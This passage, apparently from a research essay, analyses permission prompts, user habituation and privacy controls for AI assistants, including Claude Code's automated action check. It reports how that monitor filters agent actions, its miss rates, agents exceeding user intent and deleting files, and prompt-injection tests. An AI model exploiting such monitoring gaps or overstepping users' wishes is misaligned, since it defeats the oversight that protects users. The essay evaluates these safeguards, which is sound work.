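Akhawe and Felt also found signs of habituation. The most common certificate problem in Chrome made up 56% of certificate warnings, and people ignored it 82% of the time. Warnings about expired certificates were less than a third as common, and people ignored them 57% of the time and took longer to do so. Chrome repeated its warning at every visit, while Firefox by default remembered that a user had accepted a site, which exaggerates the gap between the browsers. Someone who leaves one suspicious site and visits another nine times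 ignores nine warnings out of ten in Chrome, but one out of two in Firefox.

Making a warning harder to dismiss didn't obviously help. Chrome's warnings about malicious and fake sites took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users dismissed theirs more often. Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to steer people toward leaving, which raised the share who heeded it from 37% to 62%.

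### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

An agent's permission prompts resemble Android's list more than a good browser warning, because they appear constantly and nearly always concern something harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them, compared with 93% in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026).

Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click without reading, while acknowledging that most requests are probably safe. But careful users would also approve nearly everything. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. Alice spots every dangerous request and also refuses 2.9% of the safe ones, because she would rather the agent did something else. Ben never spots a dangerous request and refuses 3.0% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 requests:

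Alice refuses 1 + 0.029 × 999 ≈ 30

Ben refuses 0 + 0.030 × 999 ≈ 30

Both approve 97%, although Alice has complete protection and Ben has none. Someone who refused only the dangerous request would approve 99.9%.

Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before it starts, and users reject 39% of these plans. This suggests that users read plans more closely than individual requests and find them easier to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans and previews of file changes give people the most information, while the most common prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that such prompts show the command but not what it will do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it permits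 whatever is in the script.

Rejecting a plan is an ordinary way to revise it, since the user stays in planning mode and tells Claude what to change. Many of the users who rejected plans probably wanted a different design rather than a safer one, so the 39% figure isn't a measure of caution.

### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

Finding out whether people are more like Alice or Ben requires showing them a request they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage.

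The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed 6 that they refused.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
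| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check blocked 937 commands, and having a person review every command as well would have raised that to 943. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. People and the check seem to miss some of the same commands, so a tired reviewer adds little protection.

The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The share blocked by the check stayed about the same throughout.

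This is the best evidence of habituation in the study, but habituation within a session can't be the main reason the testers did so badly, because they approved 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. Some may have arrived with the habit from their own work, and others may not have understood the command. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. If those who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest, they might have missed the command anyway. Tiredness could also explain part of the fall.

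### How far to trust the result

Anthropic tested its own product and published the results when it announced the check as the new default. The sample is large enough that chance can't explain the gap, but the choice of commands could affect how large the gap is. Anthropic calls the commands "clearly dangerous", and an automated check may do better with those than with actions that are harmful only because the user didn't want them.

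The testers also had nothing to lose, because they weren't working on their own projects. Laboratory studies of browser warnings had the same problem. Akhawe and Felt cite two in which 55% to 80% of participants ignored a Firefox certificate warning, compared with 33% of people who saw a similar warning in normal browsing. In one of the laboratory studies, 46% of participants said they had continued because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

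Anthropic's testers probably did worse under artificial conditions than they would have on their own computers. But for people to match the check's 89% catch rate, another 794 of the 910 who approved the command (87%) would have had to refuse it. If half of the 910 had refused, people would have caught 57%.

A better study would use volunteers who agree that harmless imitations of dangerous permission requests may appear while they work on their own projects. The volunteers would have something to lose because the projects are theirs. The researchers could place the imitations at random points to separate the effect of repetition from differences between people.

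Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The sessions came from accounts that allow their data to be used for training and analysis, and an AI model graded the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

The check's lower percentage covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't show that the check is safer overall. If the safety systems flagged one manual session in 1,000 and three automated ones in 1,000, serious harm would occur in 0.0063% of all manual sessions (0.001 × 6.3%) and 0.0072% of all automated ones (0.003 × 2.4%), so the check would be slightly worse. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates. Users also chose between the two methods themselves, and may have used them for different kinds of work.

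### What developers admit

Independent surveys suggest that developers often don't read permission requests. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, such as reading secret files or using the internet. 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review.

Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance. Reviewing code can miss harmful actions, because an agent can delete a database or read a password file and still produce a good program.

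Knowing about the dangers didn't go with closer review either. Of developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. Heavier users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. The answers are self-reported and the sample isn't representative. Still, the finding gives little reason to hope that more warnings about agents would make people read the prompts.

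Developers who inspected changes to their code line by line were an exception. They skipped close review less often when approving four of the seven types of action. Wu and colleagues suggest that line-by-line inspection gives them something concrete to check.

People who often approve an agent's requests may still want it to ask. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that time pressure, trust and the importance of the task all affect how closely people look. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may be approving out of fatigue. If a product lets people extend one approval to every similar request, an approval given when tired can become a permanent rule.

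### People who chose to be asked

Setting rules in advance seems like an obvious solution because it replaces many small decisions with a few large ones. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 American adults who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging a trip. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, including reading bank transactions and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

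One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and sent the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones, to the participant. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| How the agent got permission | Unwanted actions stopped | Average number of prompts |
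|---|---|---|
| The user decided on every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model decided which actions to send to the user | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| The user set rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 |

The group with rules did worst because its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions that the agent asked about. The people who decided on every action approved only 40% of the unwanted ones. Habituation can't explain this difference, because the group with rules saw fewer prompts. Perhaps setting rules made people feel protected, but they didn't report feeling clearly more in control than the others. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the group with rules, so the assignment wasn't completely random.

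Yan's participants stopped about 60% of unwanted actions when they decided on each one, while Anthropic's testers stopped 14% of dangerous commands. The two studies differed in many ways, including the people, the tasks and the prompts. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language, and more than a third concerned something the user hadn't asked for. Anthropic's testers had to spot one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones. People seem to pay more attention when a prompt is easy to understand and has a real chance of mattering, which fits the evidence on browser warnings.

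### The default that users were already leaving

People usually keep defaults, but many Claude Code users had abandoned its default of asking permission because the prompts kept interrupting them. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had approved some types of command in advance, mostly with rules so broad that they allowed almost anything. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

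In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the way users reviewed agents' actions played a part in 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had been uninformative. The reports can't show how often letting agents act without asking leads to damage, because people don't file reports when nothing goes wrong.

Some of these users may have been supervising the agent in another way. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites earlier Anthropic figures showing that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. Interrupting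 can stop an agent heading in the wrong direction, but it is too late once the agent has permanently deleted something.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced an automated check as an alternative in March 2026, but users had to turn it on. On August 14 it became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans (Hall 2026, *PSA*). People who had already chosen another default kept it, though some were asked once about switching.

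Anthropic announced on October 22 that it would extend the new default to most Claude apps on those plans the following week. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now describes it as the default on every plan for people who use Claude Code from the command line or in the code editor VS Code. Organizations with settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in manual mode. The published test results cover only Claude Code, so they don't show how well the check works in the other apps.

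### How the automated check decides

Some actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, skip the check because they can do little lasting harm. The check reviews most others in two stages. A fast filter flags anything that might be dangerous, and a slower review reconsiders those actions. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to win approval.

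Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. Adding the slower review cut that to 0.4% but let through more of the dangerous actions. The full check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic has since strengthened the check.

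In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work hasn't necessarily agreed to let it erase a project's shared history. A user who read the request carefully would have an advantage here, because they know what they meant.

When the check blocks an action, Claude normally looks for a safer way to do the job and sometimes asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. An alternative would be to ask the user about every action that the check flags. Suppose two actions in 1,000 are dangerous, and the check flags 89% of those and 0.4% of the harmless ones:

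0.89 × 2 + 0.004 × 998 = 1.8 + 4.0 = 5.8 prompts

The user would see about six prompts instead of 1,000, and nearly a third of them would concern a real danger. But people would still approve some dangerous actions. If they refused 54% of those they were asked about, as in Yan's group with a model, the check and the user together would stop 0.89 × 0.54 = 48% of dangerous actions, compared with 89% if the check simply blocked them. These figures come from different studies, so the result is only a rough guide. It does show that letting people overrule the check would let more dangerous actions through, but it is also the only way the four harmless actions could go ahead.

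### What users gained and gave up

Users no longer have to choose between constant interruptions and no protection. Those who had switched off their prompts gain the most, because they had no review before. Claude Code can also work for hours while its user does something else. Anthropic reports that users on business plans who adopted the check submit about 25% more code changes, though people who choose such a feature may already have been more productive.

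People who did read every request may be worse off. Anthropic said in March that for them the move away from manual approval is "arguably a regression", and it still recommends that people review changes to important live systems themselves. These users can switch back to manual approval, but they now have to notice the new default and change it.

Protection against hidden malicious instructions is harder to judge. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the check on. But only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran without permission checks. At that rate, fewer than one of the 720 attacks would be expected to succeed without the check, so the test is much stronger evidence that the models resist these attacks than that the check stops them.

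The developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to approve everything doesn't work. But he notes that Anthropic's check missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation. He doubts that it could stop an agent from installing an innocent-looking program that steals data, and would rather keep agents away from anything that could do harm in the wrong hands. That protection doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but somebody has to decide in advance what the agent will need.

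Any flaw in an automated check also affects everyone who uses it, so an attacker who finds the flaw can exploit it repeatedly. When thousands of people review requests themselves, one person's lapse has no effect on the next person's decision. However, Anthropic can fix a flaw in the check for everyone at once, which nobody can do for human inattention.

Users also lose some chances to correct the agent. The prompts regularly showed them what it was doing, and only 20% of the developers in Wu's survey kept logs or audited their agents' actions. The new default also encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask what the user meant. Yet 57% of those developers wanted agents to stop when instructions were unclear, and 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, the most common reason given. A check for dangerous actions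 won't necessarily catch these mistakes, because the actions involved may be safe.

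## What the record predicts for configurable AI assistants

Many Claude Code users abandoned a default that kept interrupting them, while hardly any Instagram users looked for encryption. Both results make sense given the effort each control required. We can use the same reasoning to predict how people use AI controls for which companies haven't published usage figures.

### Five questions to ask of any control

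1. *Is the protection on by default?* Most people keep whatever they start with.
2. *Does it take effort once or every time?* People put up with a long setup more readily than with a hundred small interruptions.
3. *Do people know about it?* This matters only if they have to find it or turn it on.
4. *Does it need other people?* If so, one willing user isn't enough.
5. *Does it come with something people already want?* Password managers spread because they save typing.

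In the predictions below, high adoption means that more than 70% of the people able to use a control do so, middling means 20% to 70%, and low means under 20%. The default sets the starting prediction, which is high if the protection is on, low if it is off, and middling if everyone has to choose. The other answers can then raise or lower that prediction. This rule fits most of the older tools, but that is weak evidence for it because their results were already known when the rule was written.

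| Control | On by default? | Effort | Do people know about it? | Needs other people? | Comes with something they want? | Predicted adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on chats (ChatGPT, Gemini) | No | Once | Few do | No | No | Low |
| No training on chats (Claude) | Everyone is asked | Once | Yes | No | No | Middling |
| Temporary chats | No | Every time | Some do | No | Yes, a tidier history | Low |
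| Turning memory off | No | Once | Some do | No | No, the assistant becomes less useful | Low |
| Optional high-security mode | No | Once, plus extra login steps | Few do | No | No | Low |
| A setting for less flattery | No | Once | Few do | No | For some people | Low |
| Break reminders for teenagers | Yes | Slight | Yes | No | No | High |
| Family linking | No | Once, for two people | Some do | Yes | No | Low |
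| Approving each action in Claude Code | No | Every time | Most do | No | No | Low |
| Automated check of actions in Claude Code | Yes | Almost none | Doesn't matter | No | Yes, fewer interruptions | High |

Some of these answers are guesses, especially about what people know. The prediction for Claude's training setting assumes that neither option is preselected. If "allow" is preselected, the prediction drops to low.

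Companies could refute each prediction with figures they already hold.

| Control | The prediction is wrong if |
|---|---|
| No training on chats (ChatGPT, Gemini) | More than 20% of personal accounts have training off |
| No training on chats (Claude) | Fewer than 20% or more than 70% of the people asked refuse |
| Temporary chats | More than 20% of users start one in a typical month |
| Turning memory off | More than 20% of users have it off |
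| Optional high-security mode | More than 20% of eligible users turn it on |
| A setting for less flattery | More than 20% choose it when the usual tone is the default |
| Break reminders for teenagers | More than 30% turn them off, if they are able to |
| Family linking | More than 20% of teenagers' accounts have a linked parent |
| Approving each action in Claude Code | More than 20% of new users are in manual mode after three months |
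| Automated check of actions in Claude Code | Fewer than 70% of new users still have it on after three months |

### How the predictions compare with published figures

For *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), Kwesi, Cao and colleagues surveyed 354 Americans who use chatbots for emotional support at least once a month. They found nine kinds of privacy and security control in 87 chatbot apps, then showed each participant four of the nine.

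Of those who saw the training opt-out, 14% said they had used it for emotional conversations. About 157 people saw each control, so the true figure could be between 9% and 19%, which is still low. People who discuss their depression with a chatbot have more reason to want privacy than people who ask it for recipes, so the rate among all users could be lower. Only 4% had used local-only processing, which runs the AI on the user's own device. Many participants didn't understand it, and one thought it was for continuing a chat on another device.

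Deleting a conversation is a harder case for the five questions. It isn't automatic and takes effort every time, so the rule predicts that few people will do it, yet 46% had. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, a 2026 study of women who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, similarly found that only three participants had used the privacy and security settings, while 14 had deleted their conversations or planned to.

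Deletion may do better because people can see it work. An embarrassing chat disappears from the list, where a partner or roommate might have found it. We could count that as "something people already want", but the rule can fit any result if we answer the fifth question only after seeing the usage figures, so anyone using it should write down the answers first.

The prediction that few people will use temporary chats is the most likely to be wrong, because these chats have the same visible benefit as deletion. Kwesi's participants found the two about equally attractive, and some liked being able to vent without coming across the conversation later. But people have to start a temporary chat before they say anything sensitive, whereas they can delete an ordinary chat afterward if they regret it.

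The closest evidence on high-security modes is about multifactor authentication, such as a code sent to a phone. Participants thought it protected them about as well as deletion did, but it did less to make them want to use a chatbot. Twenty-two people complained about the effort, and one pointed out that logging in is harder when you are depressed. Because authentication was compared with deletion, the result doesn't show that an extra login step drives people away altogether. Low adoption of a high-security mode would also matter less if the few people at high risk used it.

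The useful measure of a break reminder is what people do after seeing it. OpenAI gives teenagers more frequent reminders if they use ChatGPT for a long time. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of the teenage conversations where a reminder appeared. But many chats end within any given five minutes, even without a reminder. If 35% would have stopped anyway, the reminder accounts for at most 15 percentage points. OpenAI could measure the effect by randomly leaving out some reminders, and could check whether teenagers respond less to their tenth reminder than to their first.

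The closest comparison for family linking is Snapchat, where about 2% of American teenagers had linked accounts. Torney and Radesky say that parental controls fail most families because people don't understand or adopt them. When Claude Code still asked for approval by default, half of its command-line users had approved some commands in advance, so few new users seem likely to turn approval requests back on.

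Zou found that knowledge of training practices is about half as common among the oldest users as among the youngest, while concern is about the same. If ignorance is a large part of why people don't opt out of training, older users should opt out less often than younger ones, but the gap should mostly disappear on an assistant that asks every user to choose.

### One safety setting, shipped three ways

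Suppose an assistant with 100 million users gets a setting called "check risky advice with a second source". When someone asks about medicine, law or money, the assistant checks its answer against an independent source and warns the user if they disagree. The check adds ten seconds to each answer. The company could leave the setting off, make everyone choose, or turn it on for everyone.

The figures below are assumptions. People who seek out the setting probably want it more, so they keep it on more often and pay more attention to its warnings.

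| | Opt-in | Active choice | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know about it or don't need to | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Of those, turn it on or start with it on | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Of those, keep it on | 90% | 85% | 80% |
| **Have the check on** | **4.5%** | **42.5%** | **80%** |
| Of those, heed its warnings | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| **Use it effectively** | **3.6%** | **25.5%** | **32%** |

With the opt-in version, 3.6 million people will use the check effectively, compared with 25.5 million with the active choice and 32 million with the opt-out version. The opt-out version is far ahead of the active choice in adoption, but leads by only 6.5 million people in effective use. If fewer than 32% of the people who have the check by default heed its warnings, the active choice protects more people (25.5 ÷ 80 ≈ 0.32).

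The check also has to be worth the wait. Someone who asks four risky questions a month waits eight minutes a year in total (48 × 10 seconds). Suppose one risky answer in 200 contains a serious error, the check catches half of these, and the user heeds 40% of the warnings. The number of serious errors avoided per user each year is then:

48 × 0.005 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.048

The check therefore saves time overall only if a serious error takes at least 167 minutes of the victim's time (8 ÷ 0.048). A wrong dose of medicine could easily take that much, but a poor tip about a bank account might not. The company could turn the check on by default for medicine and leave it optional for minor money questions.

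The assistant could also check its answer before showing it and correct the mistake itself. Everyone with the check turned on would benefit, whether or not they read warnings. But users wouldn't see that the sources had disagreed, so they couldn't notice when the assistant had trusted the wrong one.

### When the assistant can explain its own settings

Predictions based on older tools may turn out too pessimistic for AI assistants. PGP came with a manual, and phone users have to look through a settings menu on their own. An assistant could answer "Do you train on my chats?" and then offer to turn training off, which would remove most of the effort of finding the setting and some of users' ignorance about it.

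But someone still has to bring up privacy before users look for the settings. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) reports a study in which ten computer science students used an imitation of ChatGPT to summarize emails, search contracts and draft messages. The documents contained details such as names and social security numbers. The researchers didn't tell the students that the study was about privacy. In the first session, no student looked for the training or memory settings, although both were in the usual menu.

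In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send certain personal details. It offered to remove or disguise them and had shortcuts to the settings for opting out of training and turning off memory. Eight students explored the settings and five used at least one. Four opted out of training and two turned off memory. Seven gave reasons for keeping memory on, mainly that it improved the answers or saved them from repeating instructions.

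In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), seven of ten students said that using a privacy panel had made them think more about privacy or become more careful. Checking their chats a month later would be better evidence than their own reports. Ten students are too few to estimate how the public would behave, and the documents weren't their own. The panel always came second, when they may have guessed what the study was about. Still, all ten had the technical background to find the settings, and none did until they were shown the panel.

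People disagree about when they want to make such decisions. In *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a survey about the hidden instructions companies give their assistants, 47% wanted to configure them in a settings menu, 38% at first use and 35% in individual chats. Because people rarely visit settings menus, an assistant could instead mention a setting when it becomes relevant, such as when someone pastes in a medical report.

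An assistant's explanation may also favor the company that made the assistant. One of Nezhad's students said she would opt out of training, but decided to keep sharing her data after reading a description that matched ChatGPT's own. An assistant could be even more persuasive because it can answer objections. Outsiders could test for this by having some people read a neutral description and others ask the assistant, then comparing how many in each group opt out.

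Letting an assistant change settings on request also creates a risk that instructions hidden in a web page could make it turn off its own protections. A sensible rule would let the assistant tighten a setting immediately but require the user to confirm any loosening on a separate screen.

### Letting an assistant decide

An assistant could go further and make privacy decisions on the user's behalf. In *Acceptability of AI Assistants for Privacy*, Xu, Tamò-Larrieux and Rossi (2025) held five focus groups in 2023 and 2024, asking 11 experts and 26 potential users about an imaginary assistant that would learn a person's preferences and handle things like cookie notices.

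Participants liked the idea of saving time and thought such an assistant might resist manipulative designs better than they could. But they didn't want it to decide anything without their approval, and they wanted to be able to override it, see reports of what it had done, and quickly have their data deleted. These demands conflict with saving time. Requiring approval for every decision would bring back the prompts that people approve without reading. Approving a general rule once and reviewing a short weekly report might be a reasonable compromise.

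All the groups distrusted large technology companies as providers. Many thought a public body would be more trustworthy, though some feared government surveillance, and some users concluded that private companies were the more realistic option. Some users also doubted that they needed an assistant, because they had never been harmed by managing their privacy themselves. The users came from a Dutch law faculty and none had tried a working assistant, so their answers are a better guide to likely objections than to future adoption.

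Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences*, argue that agents should learn what users want instead of waiting for them to set controls. In their proposal, *R*(*C*, *a*) is the value that a user places on action *a* in context *C*, counting both its usefulness and its privacy risk. The agent doesn't know *R*, so it uses the user's past feedback *H* to estimate it and picks the action with the highest expected value:

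a* = argmax E[R(C, a) | H]

The agent updates its estimate after each piece of feedback, which works only if the feedback reflects what the user wants. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that Alice minds sharing her location. If she minds, she approves a request 20% of the time, and if she doesn't, 90% of the time. After she approves one, the chance that she minds falls to:

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 18%

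If she is tired and would approve 80% of requests even if she minded, her approval lowers the chance that she minds only to 47%. An agent that can't tell whether she is tired will learn a preference she doesn't have.

### How well can software predict permission choices?

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tried to predict which data people would let an AI assistant share. They analyzed the answers of 203 Americans who had imagined training a personal assistant and decided what it could share with services such as travel sites and banks. Participants could choose "always", "never", or a one-time yes or no, after which the assistant would ask again. The software based its predictions on a person's earlier choices, background and attitudes, along with the choices of similar people.

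The software predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, but 69% of the decisions were to share, so a program that approved everything would have been right that often. With no record of a person's earlier choices, the software got only 66.9% right. Adding their choices from one to four earlier tasks raised this to 77.7%.

The mistakes are easier to judge as numbers of requests. The software wrongly allowed 15.2% of the requests people would refuse and wrongly blocked 14.8% of those they would allow. Out of 100 requests, 31 of which the user would refuse:

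31 × 0.152 = 4.7 wrongly allowed

69 × 0.148 = 10.2 wrongly blocked

An agent that leaked something in five of every 100 requests would be hard to trust with medical records. When the software decided only the requests it was confident about, it was right 94.4% of the time, but those made up just 25.9% of requests, so the user would still have to answer the other 74 out of 100.

It did badly on some of the most sensitive data. It was 59% accurate on payment details and blocked 87.5% of those that people were willing to share. Wrongly blocking a payment is usually safer than wrongly allowing one, but someone trying to book a flight would soon turn the feature off.

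The test also left out every answer in which people wanted the assistant to ask again, which was more than half of all answers. Those are probably the decisions people found hardest. The software learned from people who often shared too much. When they wrongly believed that a task needed some piece of data, they shared it 78% of the time. Software that copied their choices perfectly would repeat that mistake.

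### Should companies set safe defaults because users won't?

If most people never change their settings, the obvious answer is for the company to choose safe ones. The argument goes:

1. Most people keep the settings they start with.
2. The company decides what those settings are.
3. The safer setting would serve most people better.
4. The company can tell which setting is safer and will choose it even when another would be more profitable.
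5. So the company should make the safer setting the default and let people change it.

The evidence for the first step is good, and the second is true of most consumer assistants. The third and fourth are harder to defend.

Wu, Yang and colleagues report how much people's choices about sharing varied for each kind of data. If they counted each answer as either sharing or refusing, their figures imply that about 98% of people made the same choice about their music history but split roughly in half over account passwords. One default could then suit nearly everyone for music history, but any default for passwords would go against what about half of people want.

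The argument starts from the claim that most people don't change defaults. The usual reply, that people who dislike a default can change it, doesn't address that claim.

A better reply compares the two possible mistakes. Suppose a fraction *q* of people want a protection, and each of them loses *L* without it, while everyone else loses *U* if they get it unasked. If nobody changes the setting, the safe default does less harm when:

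q × L > (1 − q) × U

If a leaked password does 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary block, the safe default is better even if only 10% of people want it, since the expected harm is 0.1 × 20 = 2 without it and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 with it. When the two harms are similar and users are divided, the company should ask users which they prefer.

**A feature that makes one person safer can put another at risk.** An alert to a parent might save a suicidal teenager, but it might also tell an abusive parent that their child has asked for help. Even for a single user, a feature can reduce one risk and increase another. A required login would reassure some people and worry others. In Kwesi's study, 121 people thought a login protected them by keeping others out of their chats, while 110 felt safer when nothing connected the chats to their name.

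Companies can avoid some of these conflicts by offering better options, such as letting a teenager name a different trusted adult in advance. But others will remain. Meta can't both make Instagram messages unreadable to itself and scan them for child abuse. Calling either choice "the safe default" hides the question of whose safety comes first.

**Companies make mistakes and have interests of their own.** *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) collects social media complaints about AI. One person began keeping a dated record of their privacy settings after finding that major updates kept changing them back. Another said a platform required screenshots proving its AI had their personal information before letting them opt out of training. Complaints like these can't show how common the problems are, and an update can reset a setting by accident. But a company that earns money from chats has less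 reason to fix such a bug quickly.

Auditors could check a company's choices by creating test accounts, changing the settings and looking at them again after every update. A regulator could also require companies to ask before loosening a protection that someone is already using. These measures would help against self-interest but not much against honest misjudgment, because a company can apply a harmful default in good faith. To catch such mistakes, it would need to try the default on some users first and publish the results.

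### When feeling in control leads to more risk

Controls can also backfire by making people feel safe. Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein studied this *control paradox*, and Kwesi and colleagues summarize it as the idea that giving people more control over their data can increase the risk they run by disclosing it.

One of Nezhad's students stopped using the panel to disguise personal details after he opted out of training and turned off memory, because he trusted the company not to train on them. But opting out of training doesn't stop a company from storing a chat or a hacker from stealing it.

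Suppose a control removes a fraction *r* of the risk in each piece of information, and people respond by sharing *k* times as much. Their total risk rises if:

k × (1 − r) > 1

The paradox is most dangerous when a control is weak but sounds strong. If training accounts for 20% of the risk, opting out leaves 80%. Someone who then shares 25% more is back to the original risk (1.25 × 0.8 = 1), and someone who shares twice as much has 60% more risk than before. If a control removed 90% of the risk, they would have to share ten times as much to cancel the benefit.

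The paradox also affects safe defaults that companies advertise. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* warns that the product could give parents "false confidence in guardrails that frequently don't work". A parent who expects an alert may stop asking how their child is. A protection that works silently, such as web encryption, gives people less reason to relax because most don't know it's there.

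Controls don't always make people feel safer. Of the nine in Kwesi's study, the training opt-out did the least to make people feel protected. Reading about it made many participants realize that a company might train on their chats. About one in six participants doubted that any control could really protect them. These people are unlikely to overshare because a control exists, but they may not bother to use it either.

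Companies could respond to both groups by stating a control's limits next to the switch. For example, "We won't train on your chats, but we still store them for 30 days" would warn users who trust the control and give those who doubt it a specific promise to check. A company could test the wording by showing it to a random subset of users and measuring how many opt out and how much personal information they share afterward.
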